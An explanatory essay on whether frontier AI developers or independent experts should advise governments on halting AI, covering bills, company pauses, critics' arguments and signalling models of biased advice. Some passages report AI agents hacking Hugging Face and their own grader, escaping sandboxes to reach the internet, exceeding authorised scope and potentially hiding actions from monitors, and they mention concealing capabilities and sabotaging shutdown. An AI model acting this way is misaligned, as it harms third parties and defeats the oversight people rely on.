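# Who should advise governments on halting frontier AI: developers or independent experts

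## What a halt is and who advises on it today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026, employees and chief executives of some of these developers called for slower progress, and members of the US Congress introduced bills that would let the government switch off individual systems or stop frontier development. A government considering such a step needs to know what the models can do and what a stop would involve, and many of the people who know this best work for the companies that would have to stop.

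### Models, training runs and compute

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to an input. A developer sets the weights in a training run, which takes weeks or months. Chips pass text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time to improve the result. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge, and later stages train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Using the finished model is a separate activity called inference. A government could stop a developer from training its next model but leave today's models in service, or it could withdraw a model from use while the developer trains a successor.

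Both activities run on specialised processors called AI chips, the best known of which are Nvidia's data-centre accelerators. Developers install tens of thousands of them in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal networks that the chips need to work together on one job. Compute is the amount of calculation the chips perform, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

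Lawmakers can also use compute to define which models a rule covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the oversight of frontier AI, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A chip with the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days at peak speed, and a good deal longer in a real training run, where chips fall well short of their peak. The threshold is convenient because a developer can work out its compute before anyone knows what the model can do. It is also crude, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with compute below the threshold.

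### Halts, pauses and pacing

A halt is a stop to frontier AI development that governments order or agree among themselves. It can be a pause, which is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met, or a shutdown, which has no intended end. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has elements of both. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would shut down one line of work by permanently prohibiting superintelligence. The sponsors define this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. The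 pause would end when the rules exist, even if the danger has not fallen.

A developer that postpones its own work can restart whenever it chooses, so the delay is not a halt in this sense. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but neither waiting period binds other companies.

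Amodei wants the whole AI industry to adopt what he calls "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So a person can campaign for slower AI and oppose a halt, and newspapers use "slowdown" for both pacing and halting. The line between the two is less firm than Amodei's wording suggests, because pacing would become a pause if a company could not begin its next training run until evaluators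 had confirmed its safeguards, and the evaluators kept refusing.

### Evidence, advice, a vote, a veto

"Consulting the industry" can mean at least four things. A developer gives evidence when it hands over facts, records or test results and leaves the conclusion to others. It advises when it recommends a decision that the government remains free to reject. It votes when it sits on the body that decides and its choice counts towards the result. Several developers with the same interest might carry a vote that one would lose alone. A developer holds a veto when it can block the decision by refusing consent.

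Amodei's public essays are advice, and so was the lobbying of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang pressed the Trump administration for months before it agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Although he succeeded, Huang was an adviser and not a decision-maker, because the administration could have refused him.

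A company's veto over a halt is seldom written down. It arises when a rule binds only the companies that accept it, because each company then decides for itself whether to stop. Evidence can also become advice. If a government cannot check a developer's statement that a model is safe, that statement is in practice a recommendation.

### The five questions

Whether to halt frontier AI is really five questions, and they call for different kinds of knowledge:

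1. Is the danger great enough to stop, and later low enough to resume?
2. Can governments stop the supply of AI chips and count the chips that exist?
3. Can anyone see what the chips are doing?
4. Would inspectors catch a company or a state that cheated?
5. Is a halt worth its cost?

Assessing the danger is a job for people who test models and study how they fail. Their work continues during a halt because someone has to judge whether the halt can end, and that decision may require different tests from the ones that justified stopping.

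Whether a halt would hold depends on tracking chips, monitoring their use and detecting cheating, and solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A perfect register of chips would show an official where each chip is and who bought it, but not whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. The buyer may not even be the user. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against in November 2026. Monitoring that works on willing companies may also fail against one that hides a data centre.

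How good the inspection has to be depends on the danger the halt is meant to prevent. If a single secret training run could cause a catastrophe, the halt fails if inspectors miss even one. If the main worry is the general speed of the industry, governments could tolerate some cheating.

Elected governments should judge whether a halt is worth what society would lose by it. Economists can estimate some of the losses, such as lower output, less investment and delayed medicines, but their estimates rest on forecasts as contested as the forecasts of danger. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year pause would lead to a very large number of deaths that AI could have prevented. The number would be far smaller if AI would speed up medicine only modestly. Even a good estimate would not settle how much present benefit a society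 should give up to reduce a risk of disaster. Whoever makes that choice makes it on behalf of everyone who would bear the consequences, and voters can remove elected politicians who make it badly.

To call a halt "infeasible and undesirable" is to answer all five questions at once. Anthropic's chief executive has inside knowledge of his own company's models. He has no comparable advantage on counting chips or policing states, and his view of what a halt would sacrifice is that of one citizen with a large stake in the outcome.

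### How the choice became live in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking ability. The same month, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked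 computers. This is a worry rather than a measurement, but it is specific enough that events could refute it.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. The second step would give developers something close to a vote, rather than only an advisory role, because they would help set the limits on their own progress. Amodei later summarised this step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace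 of AI.

In September, President Donald Trump signed a looser AI agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six chief executives: Amodei, Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The accord left room for later regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nothing compels the signatories to comply, so each can in effect refuse any limit on its own work.

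On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, examine existing law and recommend how the federal government should respond. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due at the beginning of February 2027, although the White House may extend the work.

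The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and the members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reported. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks also take part as outsiders. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the White House's panel of outside advisers, too. None of the people named in that report is an AI scientist. Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

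Its chairman had made up his mind on a pause before the review began. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in a television interview on 30 September, Clayton rejected pausing more advanced models and argued that it would be unsound for the United States to back away while other countries went on. He has since said that "the risk of not being first is high". This is a reasonable argument against a halt by one country alone, but it has much less force against a halt that rival states join and can verify, so the questions about chips, monitoring and cheating bear on it.

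Officials also told the press that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes an interview in which Bessent similarly said that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility". Developers are not among the reported members of the Force, but under this policy they still make most decisions about restraint.

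### Representative Lieu's shutdown bill

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the government order a company to shut down a system. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

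The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, currently Clayton, but neither could block the order. The provision names no scientific body or outside evaluator.

The bill requires developers to give evidence and lets them object to an order, but it doesn't let them veto one. They must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, and after an order they must preserve the model's weights and operating records for inspectors. A company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the petition fails if the Secretary hasn't answered after five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost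 it up to $20 million a day.

The power is narrower than its name suggests, because the bill requires the Secretary to determine first that an incident has occurred. A forecast of danger, however well founded, would not be enough. The sponsors' summary, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the power more broadly, saying the Secretary could act against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Some qualifying incidents involve no damage, such as a model concealing a capability from a monitoring mechanism or sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Others require at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses.

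Incidents inside structured testing do not count either. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover the kind of event that preceded it. The Secretary may order actions that include stopping inference, ending users' access and shutting the system down. The list does not include stopping training, though it is open-ended, so a government lawyer could argue for more. On a plain reading, however, the bill lets the Secretary take one company's model out of use, which is not a halt.

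### Congress in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. Lieu's is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The Sanders bill is also in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A developer's staff and its management can give a government opposite advice. The Sanders bill's endorsers, for example, include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself and not his employer.

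Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, effective in January, and House Democrats have chosen Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. But in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. The leading proposals concern federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency. Most of these would give the government more evidence but would not settle who decides what to do with it.

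Lawmakers have not settled who should advise them either. Some Democrats favour a special committee on AI, while incoming committee chairs have lobbied to keep their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will draw on members' contacts in government, the intelligence community and the AI industry to work out what caused an incident and inform Congress's response.

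## The argument that developers should have no say

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn lawmakers against turning to contacts in the AI industry for guidance on AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, cautions officials against plans that depend on the companies' agreement.

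Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Developers gain from continuing.
2. No company head can stop the race. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or someone else would build the dangerous system instead.
3. The heads of the leading companies are not honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with.
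4. Growing capable models is a different skill from stopping them. A halt needs people who know how to make AI chips, build data centres and monitor foreign compliance.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should have no veto, vote or "sway". They are firmest about the veto, writing that a plan to avert disaster is "no plan at all" if it fails because Altman or the head of Google says no.

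The argument that developers should have no say is meant for policymakers who are already convinced of the danger, so it assumes that the danger is great enough to justify a halt. Its proponents find the companies' own posts "heavy on spin and short on substance", but suggest that newcomers can read them and judge for themselves. An undecided government has more reason to hear the companies out, because it is still assessing the danger.

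### What developers stand to lose

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives figures for the first premise. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* puts its market value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion. If a halt cut the share price by a tenth, each would lose about $1.8 billion. OpenAI, which is still private, raised money the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*.

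Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $70 billion on compute over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today. Unless the contracts provide for a halt, Anthropic would owe this money even if it couldn't train anything. The financial damage would depend on the kind of halt. Anthropic's sales in October amounted to $81 billion a year, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. A pause that stopped training but left existing models on sale would preserve most of that income, at least for a while. If the halt also withdrew those models, Anthropic would lose the income and still have to pay for the compute.

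Some slowdowns might even be profitable for developers. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors would more easily see a route to profit if the companies were not spending billions on a race. If he is right, the first premise is too simple, because developers gain from continuing only when the alternative is to stop alone or on bad terms. They would still have a conflict of interest, so a government should be wary of a developer's support for a slowdown as well as its opposition.

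Some evidence suggests that company heads will give up money for safety. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the safety work came first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI still intends to list eventually and could raise billions privately in the meantime, so the sacrifice was modest.

### Could one company stop the race?

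The developers' employees largely agree with the second premise. The more than 1,200 who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Each company does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

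These scores assume that a company head would like to win an unsafe race, in which case governments have to punish companies that race. But someone who thought that racing would probably kill everyone, himself included, might rate racing alone at 2. He would race only because he couldn't be sure that his rival was slowing down too, so a reliable way of checking on rivals might be enough. Altman has described something like this second case. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that, when asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said that he didn't know and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, and called this a race "in the fog of war".

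The head of one AI company cannot end the race alone. Altman and Amodei have both delayed training at their companies and kept their jobs, which suggests that a company head can pause training for weeks. Neither has tried a pause lasting years, so nobody knows whether investors would allow one.

The premise is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because governments are rivals too. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, argues that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, and that states which kept to an agreement could not force a powerful state to comply. If rivalry rules out a halt by one company, it might also rule out a halt by governments. The usual reply is that governments have powers companies lack, such as controlling the supply of chips and inspecting data centres, but whether those powers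 would be enough is a technical question.

### The companies' record on pausing

Yudkowsky and Soares give the least support for the third premise. They base it on "public reports and private interactions", but they name no report and describe no incident. They also say they would like to be wrong. Readers have to take the private interactions on trust, and the two men are not neutral, since they campaign for a worldwide halt and have staked their reputations on the danger. They may well be right about the people they have dealt with, but a government should not treat their impression as a finding.

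Other critics of the race judge the company heads less harshly. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had voiced the same fears for decades before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He said that the heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products and that some people in the industry want to make "tons of money". But he also thought that the heads were frightened of what they were building and hoped someone would defuse the race, and that they were wrong to believe nobody could.

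The companies' promises about pausing are easier to check. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and no longer committed to pausing when it had no significant lead over a competitor. This partly supports the third premise. It shows that a developer may withdraw a promise to pause once competition makes the promise hard to keep, which is when the public would most need the company to keep it. It is not evidence of lying, however, because Anthropic changed its policy openly.

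In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or pause it for a time, with some means of global coordination. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to stop with others but not alone. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that a company never has to keep such a promise, because at least one rival will always refuse to stop.

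OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts against the premise. It paused training on its most capable model for just over two weeks in the summer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, which OpenAI then closed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety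 tests, WSJ reports*.

Developers do sometimes stop, and these decisions must have slowed OpenAI down and probably reduced its revenue. But OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to act. Few businesses would want an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI could expect lawsuits if its models broke into another firm's computers.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. It restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards,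 but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to assess. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. If so, the delay was more a sacrifice than a pause to fix a known fault. However, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so it probably did postpone something, but outsiders still can't confirm the dates. New versions of Anthropic's models still came out in November, and smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

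All of these pauses were far shorter than advocates of a halt want. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an early pause, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The companies have sometimes stopped for weeks, on terms they set and can change. This record is a poor basis for a halt that relies on their word, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they tell the truth when a government asks what their models can do.

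### Building models and stopping them

The fourth premise is right about much of the work, since training a language model doesn't teach anyone how to trace smuggled chips or inspect a foreign data centre. But the experts whom Yudkowsky and Soares recommend are not always independent of the developers. OpenAI is investing in custom chips and data centres. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC all took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares at the time of its listing, according to Head Topics. A government that excluded Anthropic but consulted an engineer at one of those firms would still be taking advice from an employee of an Anthropic shareholder.

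Knowledge of chips and inspections also isn't enough to judge when a pause can safely end. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest talking to independent researchers and outside scientists, who are better placed to judge this but may need access to models that only a developer has.

### A veto is different from advice

Together, the premises make a strong case against giving developers a veto. A company worth more than a trillion dollars should not be able to block a halt by refusing consent, and its consent would not bind its rivals. The case against giving developers a vote is almost as strong, because they could vote as a bloc.

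The case against hearing developers' advice is weaker, because a government can reject advice. If Altman recommends against a halt, an official can allow for what OpenAI would lose from one. His inability to stop Google doesn't affect whether his reasons are good. His limited knowledge of export controls weakens his advice on that subject, but not his account of what happened in a training run. Dishonesty would be a better reason to ignore him, but officials could still use any statement they could check. Even the third premise, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, is mainly about whether governments can make deals with developers. A deal depends on what a company does later, but a test result can be useful even if the company breaks its promises.

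Those who want to exclude developers could argue that advice from powerful companies is rarely easy to set aside. Officials may come to rely on company heads they meet often, or may not know enough to see where the advice is slanted. This is the best reason for giving developers no say, and its strength depends on how well officials can correct for an adviser's interests.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an exception. If a government does need a company head's input, they write, the least bad choice is probably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Soares or both had dealt with each of the leading company heads by 2025, and Hassabis was the only one they had seen consistently keep his word. They call this recommendation low-confidence and purely relative, and add that people who know Hassabis better may have reasons to distrust him. But in making it, they concede that a developer may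 know something a government needs, and that some company heads are more trustworthy than others.

### Do the companies object to the right plans?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that company heads will "vociferously object" to the right plans. Events in September 2026 seem at first to contradict this. The Indian Express reported that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed, Elon Musk backed him, and Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct". In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI can surpass human intelligence.

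But Yudkowsky and Soares think the right plan is a worldwide halt, and Amodei opposes even a pause, so his support for a slower pace is compatible with the prediction. Anthropic's June statement is better evidence against the prediction, because the company said it wanted the world to be able to pause. Company heads may therefore accept work on the means of halting, such as verification, and object only when a government proposes to use them.

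The prediction is also a poor guide for choosing between plans. Company heads would object to a badly designed halt as loudly as to a good one, so their objections cannot show that a plan is sound. Their approval does not show that a plan is useless, either.

Some critics think the company heads asked for a slower pace because it would benefit them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused them of wanting to form a "cartel" and of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes him, adds that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb easily but start-ups cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case, adding that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both articles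 also question whether the evaluators Amodei favours are independent of Anthropic.

Some of the evidence supports the charge. Amodei's plan for agreed limits would give established developers influence over how fast their competitors move. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, so its demands did not come only from the employees who signed it. UA.News also reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further.

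Other evidence fits the argument less well. Amodei proposes that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a dangerous model, which could include one of Anthropic's. He also says the new rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier. The harm to start-ups would then depend on where the regulator drew the line, which he has not specified. Townhall names Meta as the rival most exposed to such rules, but by its own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits.

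UA.News also reports a more general objection from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He argues that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens largely out of public view, whereas the public is watching the debate about AI and is wary of the industry. Businesses lose influence as an issue becomes more politically important. This is plausible for the broad outlines of a law, but less reassuring for technical details such as thresholds and exemptions, which few voters follow and which can be worth billions to a company.

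### The case for the more cautious companies

The main opposing view is that safety depends on careful companies staying at the frontier, so governments should listen to them and avoid holding them back while others continue. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of this view in a 2023 comment. He would consider stopping AI development if he saw a reliable way to do it worldwide, but he did not think advising particular companies to shut down was a promising step towards that. He argued that partial progress could be worse than none if it slowed the relatively cautious companies and left the rest alone. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he too has a stake in the view.

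Amodei calls his version of the idea a "race to the top". He says Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, Altman matched the promise within a day, so in this case a careful company seems to have changed a rival's behaviour.

Competition can also discourage developers from pausing, as it did when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two precedents. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from outpacing the understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The AI companies are commercial rivals, like Boeing and Airbus, and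 have far more at stake.

Almost any developer can believe that it is the careful one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have heard from people who were so afraid of what Hassabis might do that they felt compelled to start their own frontier companies and get there first. If these accounts are accurate, the wish to put the technology in safer hands helped create the race.

Karnofsky's argument is against stopping some companies while others carry on. It counts against a halt that binds only American developers if Chinese ones are close behind, but it has little force against the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would cover every serious developer and be verifiable by governments.

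## How much advice from an interested party is worth

Whether a government can safely listen to developers depends on how well it can correct for their interests. Economists began to model this problem in the early 1980s. In their models, the value of advice depends on how far the adviser's aims differ from the decision-maker's and whether the decision-maker can check the adviser's claims. Medical researchers have since measured how far money shifts real experts' conclusions.

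### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and whose preferred decision differs somewhat from the decision-maker's. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't verify it.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its next model is. The danger, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The government wants a restriction exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so its ideal restriction is t. The developer doesn't want a catastrophe either, but it bears the cost of the restriction, so its ideal is t − b. The government knows b, which measures the developer's bias. If b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.6, the government wants a restriction of 0.6 and the developer wants 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the gap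 between the actual restriction and its ideal.

The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure for the danger. If the government took its figure at face value, the developer would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.6. Expecting this, the government would add 0.1 to every figure, so the developer would subtract 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In a *Corrigendum* to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

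With a bias of 0.1 there are two ranges, below 0.7 and above 0.7. If the developer reports "below 0.7", the average danger in that range is 0.35, so the government sets a restriction of 0.35. If the report is "above 0.7", it sets 0.85. The developer then has no reason to lie:

- At a danger of 0.65 it wants a restriction of 0.55. This is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it truthfully reports "below".
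- At 0.8 it wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85. It truthfully reports "above", because a lie would bring a restriction too loose even for its own taste.
- At exactly 0.7 it wants 0.6, halfway between the two, and doesn't mind which it gets.

Without advice, the government would always set a restriction of 0.5, and the variance of its error (the average squared gap between the restriction and the danger) would be 1/12, or 0.083. The developer's two-word report reduces the variance to 0.031.

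The halfway condition also limits the number of ranges, because it makes each range 4b narrower than the one below it. These differences add up, so N ranges need a total length of more than 2N(N−1)b, and the whole scale is only 1 long. The government can therefore believe at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. For a bias of 0.1, two ranges fit because they need more than 0.4, but three do not because they would need more than 1.2. The same calculation gives the following results for other values of b.

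| Developer's bias (b) | Believable messages | Variance of the government's error | Improvement on no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | none |

A government that ignored every adviser with a conflict of interest would lose a lot of information, because mildly biased advice removes most of the error. But once the bias reaches 0.25, the developer would make the same reassuring claim whatever the danger, so the claim provides no information. Both results are best cases, because the model always has another outcome in which the government ignores the developer and the developer, knowing this, says nothing useful.

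Wall Street came close to that outcome in the 1990s, when stock analysts often worked for banks that wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. Cain, in his doctoral thesis *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by the end. Analysts gave "buy" ratings to so many companies that investors could learn very little from one. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

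The government learns more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance. In the example, "above 0.7" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "below 0.7" leaves more than two thirds of it open. With a bias of 0.2, the developer admits to danger only when the level is above 0.9, so the government learns a lot from an admission, which is rare, and almost nothing from a reassurance.

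However, this depends on knowing which way the developer leans. As Cain points out, Crawford and Sobel assume the decision-maker fully understands the adviser's incentives, but real officials don't. If critics of the "cartel" are right that Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from stricter rules, b is negative on some questions, and officials should then doubt the warnings and trust the reassurances more. An official who misjudged the direction would correct the advice the wrong way and might do worse than by ignoring it.

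Bias also hurts the developer in this model. The government corrects for this bias, so the restriction still averages 0.5 and the developer gets no leniency overall, but the government makes larger mistakes, which harm the developer. An honest or even moderately biased developer therefore gains from making its claims checkable.

### Evidence that the government can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Crawford and Sobel's approach from one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate 1981 papers. They assumed that the decision-maker can verify whatever the adviser hands over, so the adviser can withhold information but can't lie. Under this assumption, the decision-maker does much better.

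Suppose the developer can either prove the danger by showing a test result or stay silent, and always prefers a lighter restriction. If the government answered silence with a restriction of 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 would show it. Silence would then mean a danger above 0.5, so the government should answer it with a restriction of 0.75. Now developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 would show theirs too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it. The government can then infer the worst result from silence, so it learns the danger in every case without forcing anyone to disclose it.

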